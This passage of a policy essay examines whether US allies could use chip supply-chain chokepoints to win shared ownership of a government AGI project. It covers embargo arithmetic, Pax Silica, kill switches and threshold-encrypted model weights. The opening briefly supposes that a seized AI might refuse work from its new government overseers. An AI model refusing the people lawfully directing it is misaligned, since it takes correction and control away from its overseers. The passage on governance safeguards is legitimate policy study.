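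The government would still need people who could tell whether the AI's research was good. The AI might also refuse some of the work, because it would have been trained by the company that had just lost control of it. The remaining staff could retrain it, but if the most experienced ones had left, the new managers might not notice mistakes. A government that waited until AI did nearly all the research would need far fewer staff, but by then the company might be powerful enough to resist a takeover.

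## Whether allies can win shared ownership through the chip supply chain

A government that took over an AI company would still need new chips every year, and the United States cannot make the best ones without other countries. Supporters of an allied consortium hope that allies can use this dependence to win shares and votes in the project. The allies would have to threaten to withhold something Washington feared losing, withstand its retaliation, and then hold it to the agreement after the project succeeded.

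### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, usually by Nvidia or another American company. Engineers draw it with software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, or from a division of Germany's Siemens that was an American company until 2017. A factory then prints the design onto discs of silicon. Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's share.

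TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and one machine costs more than $400 million, Inc. Russia reports. ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. Japanese companies supply roughly 90 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron makes almost all the equipment that applies these coatings for ASML's newest machines.

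The processor also needs very fast memory beside it to supply data without delay. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make roughly 80 per cent of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. TSMC usually joins the memory and the processor in one package. Manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn then build the packages into servers for the data centre.

The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how soon a cut-off would reduce the supply of finished AI chips.

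| Step | Who controls it | Share of world supply | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Mostly US companies | Large majority | With the next generation of chips |
| Advanced lithography | ASML, with German mirrors and lasers | 100% | A year or more for new machines, months for spare parts |
| Coatings for advanced chips | Japanese companies | Roughly 90% | Within months, as stocks run out |
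| Advanced logic chips | TSMC in Taiwan | About 90% | Within weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | Roughly 80% | Within weeks |

The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65 per cent of the world market.

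Some of those regions are not American allies. China refines almost 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, and its exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. An allied consortium would therefore face chokepoints of its own.

It is also hard to use a chokepoint against the American AI project without hurting others. If Japan stopped sending coatings to TSMC, it would hurt the project, but also Japanese carmakers and every phone company that buys from TSMC. South Korea could be more selective, because it could refuse to sell memory for one customer's AI chips and keep supplying everybody else. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are the allies that could act fastest. The Netherlands has the strongest monopoly, but withholding new ASML machines would affect the supply of chips only after a long delay.

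### What the United States could withhold in return

American companies supply several steps of the same chain. Every advanced chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. ASML's best machines use light sources that it makes in San Diego. If the US government stopped exports of those light sources, ASML could not build a complete one of these machines for any customer.

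US law also applies to goods that never enter the country. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the government can bar foreign companies from selling certain products made with American technology or equipment to certain buyers. Washington applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, American pressure also led ASML to stop selling advanced machines to China and led South Korean companies to restrict memory sales there.

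The rule lets the United States block a sale but not force one. If the Dutch government refused to license exports to the United States, American officials could not order ASML to ship its machines. They could only retaliate, and withholding the San Diego light sources would also hurt American chip buyers. Because each side can stop the other and neither can build advanced chips alone, both should have reason to bargain.

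But Washington has stronger leverage outside the chip industry. It has troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it is Taiwan's main arms supplier. Taiwan is the ally least able to use its chokepoint, because chips are a large part of the American interest in defending the island. An embargo would weaken that interest just when Taiwan most needed it.

Tariffs are a milder form of pressure. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they were coming for chip companies that did not manufacture in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). The same report puts TSMC's planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion. The chief operating officer of ASE, the largest chip-packaging company, said of moving production abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

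The more chips TSMC makes in Arizona, the less an embargo by Taiwan could achieve. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, a goal that Taiwan has called impossible. The Stimson Center noted that only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was running in May 2026. American investors are also trying to replace ASML. Inc. Russia reports that Aschenbrenner's investment fund has put $500 million into Source Foundry, a start-up founded to develop new chipmaking technology, and that at least three other start-ups want to bring lithography back to the United States. These efforts are unlikely to succeed, since ASML needed about two decades to make its technology work in a factory.

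Allies' control over parts of the chip supply chain may be most valuable if they never have to use it, because threatening an embargo would give Washington a reason to spend much more on alternative sources. South Korea responded this way in 2019, when Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese firms. South Korean factories kept running, and the government spent heavily on other sources of supply.

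### How long an embargo takes to work

An embargo would not remove the computers that a project already had. It would only stop the project from growing. Suppose a project's compute would otherwise have multiplied by 2.5 every year. If it gets no new chips for *t* years, it falls short of its expected compute by

1 − 2.5<sup>−*t*</sup>.

The shortfall is 37 per cent after six months and 60 per cent after a year.

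If the allies withheld chipmaking machines instead, the factories would keep making chips with the machines they had. At the start of the ban, the project in this example would be adding compute at a yearly rate of 0.92 times its existing stock (0.92 is the natural logarithm of 2.5). If the ban held the supply of new chips at that rate, after a year the project would have 1.92 times its original compute instead of 2.5 times, a shortfall of 23 per cent. More realistically, factories might spend a year installing machines that ASML had already delivered, so the supply would keep growing during that year and then level off.

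| Time since the ban began | No new chips | No new machines, chip output levels off at once | No new machines, chip output levels off after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 year | 60% | 23% | 0% |
| 2 years | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 3 years | 94% | 76% | 55% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of withholding machines, because better chip designs would get more computing power out of the same factories. The figures also exclude chips from Arizona and any stockpile. A project that expected trouble could buy a year's supply in advance, if its suppliers had enough chips to sell. However, cutting off spare parts and maintenance as well would make the ban work faster.

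Better training methods would further reduce the effect of an embargo. If they made each chip three times as useful every year, the project's effective compute would grow 7.5-fold in a year without an embargo and would still triple under a total one. After 12 months, the embargo would have set the project back about five and a half months. If AI systems did the research and made each chip ten times as useful in a year, the setback would be only about three and a half months. But researchers need chips for their experiments, so their methods would probably improve more slowly under an embargo than this calculation assumes.

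This weakens the allies' position if AI progress is fast. If AI systems took over AI research and reached superintelligence nine months later, stopping all chips on the first day would leave the project with half the compute it had planned to have by the end. But governments would first have to notice what was happening, agree on a response and issue the orders. If that took three months, the project would finish with 63 per cent of its planned compute. A ban on new machines would hardly have begun to work by the end of the nine months. To do comparable damage, the Netherlands and Germany would have to start two or three years before the critical moment, and nobody could tell them in advance when that would be.

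The threat would be stronger if made early, because companies plan data centres years ahead. A company that could not assure investors that it would have chips next year would struggle to borrow money for the building and the power station. The allies would therefore do best to bargain while AGI still seemed some way off, but their voters would then see the least reason to confront the United States.

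### What might bring the United States in

Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies outside the US should form a coalition and then make a deal with the US government. It lists inducements the coalition could offer and threats it could make, and admits that many of the coalition's demands look far-fetched today.

The first inducement is money. The eight other founders would pay 15 per cent of the project's costs, or $150 billion for a $1 trillion training run. The American companies do not need allied governments' money yet, since Anthropic raised $107 billion from investors when it listed its shares, but they might if costs approach $1 trillion.

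An international project might also attract better staff. Foreign researchers may be uneasy about building something that would leave their own countries powerless, and Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project or accept its security rules unless other countries were involved. The support that OpenAI and Google employees gave Anthropic against the Pentagon suggests that many researchers care who uses their work, but not that they would be happier with nine governments than with one.

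The strongest inducement allies can offer is a larger and more certain supply of chips. Companies like ASML and TSMC are cautious about expanding because they would be left with idle factories if demand fell. Allied governments could guarantee orders, press the companies to build more, and give the joint project priority. The United States could fund some of this alone, but can't make Dutch or Taiwanese companies build faster.

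Forethought would also have allies promise to sell the best chips only to the project and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, potentially including China. The value of that promise depends on who is president of the United States. In December 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist quoted in an article from the policy institute CEPA, describes American policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." A government that allows advanced chip sales to China may not offer its allies much for promising to refuse such sales.

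Allies could carry out a threat to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but it would be very costly for them. American companies are TSMC's largest customers, and an embargo would also badly damage the savings of many people in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands who own shares in these firms. A more limited restriction is a more believable threat. For example, the Dutch government could take six months to review each export licence without announcing an embargo.

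A threat to supply China instead is much less believable, because most of the allies see China as a danger and ASML could not ship its best machines there without American parts. A ban on working for American AI projects would be hard to enforce, because researchers who already live in California could stay, and some would change citizenship. Forethought also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, which are conceivable from a hostile power but not from countries that rely on the United States for their defence.

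The allies could also close their markets to American AI, which would reduce the American companies' revenue within weeks. This may be their most useful threat, because it doesn't require a chokepoint and they can apply it gradually, starting with government contracts. But allied businesses would lose the best AI systems while competitors abroad kept them, and the longer the allies waited, the more their hospitals, banks and armies would depend on those systems.

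Finally, the allies could threaten to build an AGI themselves, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing, or buy up chips and agree to use them only in a joint project. Both options take years and require Nvidia's products, which the US government can stop Nvidia from selling. The allies would also start with a small fraction of America's computing power.

Forethought replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little. Suppose sharing the project would reduce its value to Washington by 3 per cent, and an embargo would reduce it by 40 per cent. Sharing would then be the better choice if the chance of an embargo was above 7.5 per cent. But if sharing reduced the value by 20 per cent, the chance of an embargo would have to be above 50 per cent. Allies who wanted real power, such as a right to block the release of a model or to stop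 the Americans from decrypting it, would be asking for more, so their threat would have to be more credible.

The allies also face a problem of timing. Forethought considers it more likely that American leaders will expect AI to matter about as much as electricity than that they will take an intelligence explosion seriously. In the first case, few allied governments would risk a trade war over AI. In the second, an embargo becomes much more plausible because countries would fear losing all their power, but judging by the table above, the embargo might come too late. The allies' best opportunity is a period in between, when governments believe the danger is real and still have a couple of years to act.

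### Pax Silica as a test

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, shows what the allies have obtained so far without making threats. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Paraguay joined in October, offering minerals and hydroelectric power. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026) reports that an American company will also build a data centre there.

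The Netherlands at first attended only as a partner and declined to sign the Pax Silica declaration despite repeated American approaches, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). It signed in June 2026, along with Germany and the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. France, however, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

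Seven of the nine countries that Forethought wants as founders of its consortium had signed the declaration by June, according to the full list in Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). Canada and New Zealand had not. Taiwan had not signed either, though it had endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate statement with the United States in January. It sent a deputy minister to the June summit as a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, but it has a looser connection to the group than Kazakhstan or El Salvador.

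When the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, its minister Saeed Al Hajeri said membership would bring technology few countries have, faster approval for investments in the United States, and "seats on the table", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, whose industries are part of the American-led system, from clients, which only buy from it, and expects allies to get chips first in a shortage. These benefits are valuable, but the United States decides which countries count as allies.

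The group's investment fund does not share ownership of frontier AI either. Washington contributed $250 million and hopes the fund will draw up to $1 trillion from its partners (Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*). The investors include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala, and the projects include mineral processing plants, railways and highways (Rai, in *GCC wealth funds, SoftBank and Temasek part of US investment consortium*). An investor in a refinery gets a share of its profits but no say over the AI models that run on chips made with its metals.

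Allied companies have had trouble joining even American sales of AI. The US government promotes packages of chips, models and services for foreign buyers, but the Atlantic Council found that non-US companies appeared ineligible to join the groups that offer them.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together and to set up working groups, with five proposed on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience. None has authority over training or release. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued its own rule the same day to keep Chinese companies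 from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The US government still makes some of the most important decisions about allied data centres.

No member has gained a vote on what an American company trains or releases. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* names frontier models as one area for partnership, but commits its signatories only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Because it is not legally binding, the Dutch and the Germans can still withhold machines later, but they have supported an American-led arrangement without getting a firm promise in return.

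This is weak evidence about what a determined coalition could win, because nobody in Pax Silica seems to have asked for votes, but it is better evidence about what the governments want at present. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said in June that governments should view AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, and that 35 countries signed a statement along those lines. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he also spoke of making American-led systems "the global default". A consortium that wanted to monopolise AGI so that it could slow down would need almost the opposite policy.

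Allies might still find the working group on security useful for requesting test results from American laboratories or prompt reports of incidents. Washington could grant these requests without giving up control, and allies would then have better information if they wanted to negotiate for more.

### Kill switches and divided weights

Even if the allies won votes, the United States might agree to share a project while it needed their chips, then take it over once it had AGI. Forethought's plan tries to prevent this with shared kill switches and encrypted weights that only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock.

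Cryptographers have a reliable way to divide the key to an encrypted file. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each government one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two governments can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. One government alone can't work out the key, because a line through its point could cross the axis at any number. To require six governments out of nine, the computer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

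This protects weights in storage. But chips need the weights in readable form to run a model, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them then. Special hardware can decrypt the weights inside the chip and keep them hidden from the operator. But American companies would probably design that hardware, so the allies would need to check it for back doors.

Engineers could instead split a running model between countries, so that no site ever had all of it. This would be slow, because a language model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and the data for each fragment would have to cross the Atlantic and return. Light in a glass fibre takes about 62 milliseconds to go from Washington to Amsterdam and back, so these trips would add at least 80 seconds to an answer of 1,000 words, or about 1,300 fragments. The system could work on many answers at once, so it might still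 be useful for some jobs, but a competitor with the whole model in one place would be much faster.

The United States is one of nine founders, so the two-thirds rule would also let the other eight decrypt the weights without its consent. An American president would almost certainly demand a veto. The allies could accept one, since their purpose is to stop the United States from acting alone, and any four of them could still block decryption.

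If each founding government could use a kill switch to stop the data centres by itself, one government's mistake would halt the project. If each government had a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake in a given year, the chance of a false shutdown that year would be almost 9 per cent. Requiring several governments to act together would prevent most false shutdowns, but it would also give an American government that had decided to break away more time to disconnect the switch. Bostrom's version, in which the machines run only while enough governments keep sending signed messages, is harder to defeat by cutting a cable, though engineers with physical possession of the chips might still eventually find a way around it.

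Placing half the computers abroad would do more, because it does not depend on a clever device. If the project's compute were growing 2.5 times a year and the United States seized the half on its territory, it would have as much as the whole project had about nine months earlier. The allies would have the other half, spread over several countries, and would need the model weights to make good use of it. A nine-month setback is a real penalty for a government that fears a close competitor, but it may not deter one that already has superintelligence.

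### Britain in 1946

Britain had a veto over the atomic bomb for more than four years. At Quebec in August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or give others information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington to oversee the work. In July 1945 the British members gave their government's consent to using the bomb against Japan, though by then their consent was close to a formality.

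In September 1944 the two leaders had also agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war unless they ended it together. Neither agreement was a treaty, and Congress did not know about them. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not find their copy of the second agreement because someone had filed it among naval papers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited sharing the information Britain wanted. Senator McMahon, who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed it if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

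Britain still had a chokepoint in uranium ore. The wartime partners bought the ore together from the Belgian Congo, and after the war Britain was receiving half of it, while the Americans needed more for their bombs. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got all the Congo's ore for the next two years, and Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb in return for limited technical information. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb.

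The episode is discouraging for the allies, because Britain gave up control in return for access, and Pax Silica already offers its members access without control. But Britain's original agreement was secret and depended on two men. A public treaty with Senate approval would be harder to forget, though Congress could still override it in American law. Britain had also done most of its useful work before the dispute began, so it had little left to withhold except the uranium.

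### Turkey in 2019

Making essential parts did not protect Turkey's place in the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey joined as a partner in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 different parts and were the only supplier of about 400 of them. In July 2019 Turkey received a Russian air-defence system, which American officials feared would collect information about the fighter. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme within a week.

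The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on finding new suppliers, a small sum for a programme that costs hundreds of billions. It did not go without the parts in the meantime, because Turkish companies kept delivering some of them into 2022, although the Turkish air force received no aircraft. The other partners stayed in the programme and signed a new agreement without Turkey.

Washington had warned Turkey repeatedly about the Russian purchase, so the expulsion was punishment for Turkey's choice, not a sudden attempt to take everything. Turkey's parts were also much easier to replace than ASML's machines. Another company can learn to make a section of fuselage in a year or two, but nobody has yet matched ASML's best machines. The Netherlands would therefore be much harder to expel than Turkey was. A country that supplied only minerals or money would be about as easy to expel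 as Turkey.

Both precedents suggest that a supplier is safest while it still has something important to deliver. The allies could therefore supply an AI project in instalments. The Dutch government might license spare parts and maintenance for six months at a time, and South Korea could do the same with memory, renewing the licences only if the United States had kept the treaty. The project could stockpile supplies to outlast a short interruption, so the allies would need to limit how much it received at once. Even then, their leverage would last only until AI systems could design substitutes and American factories could produce them.
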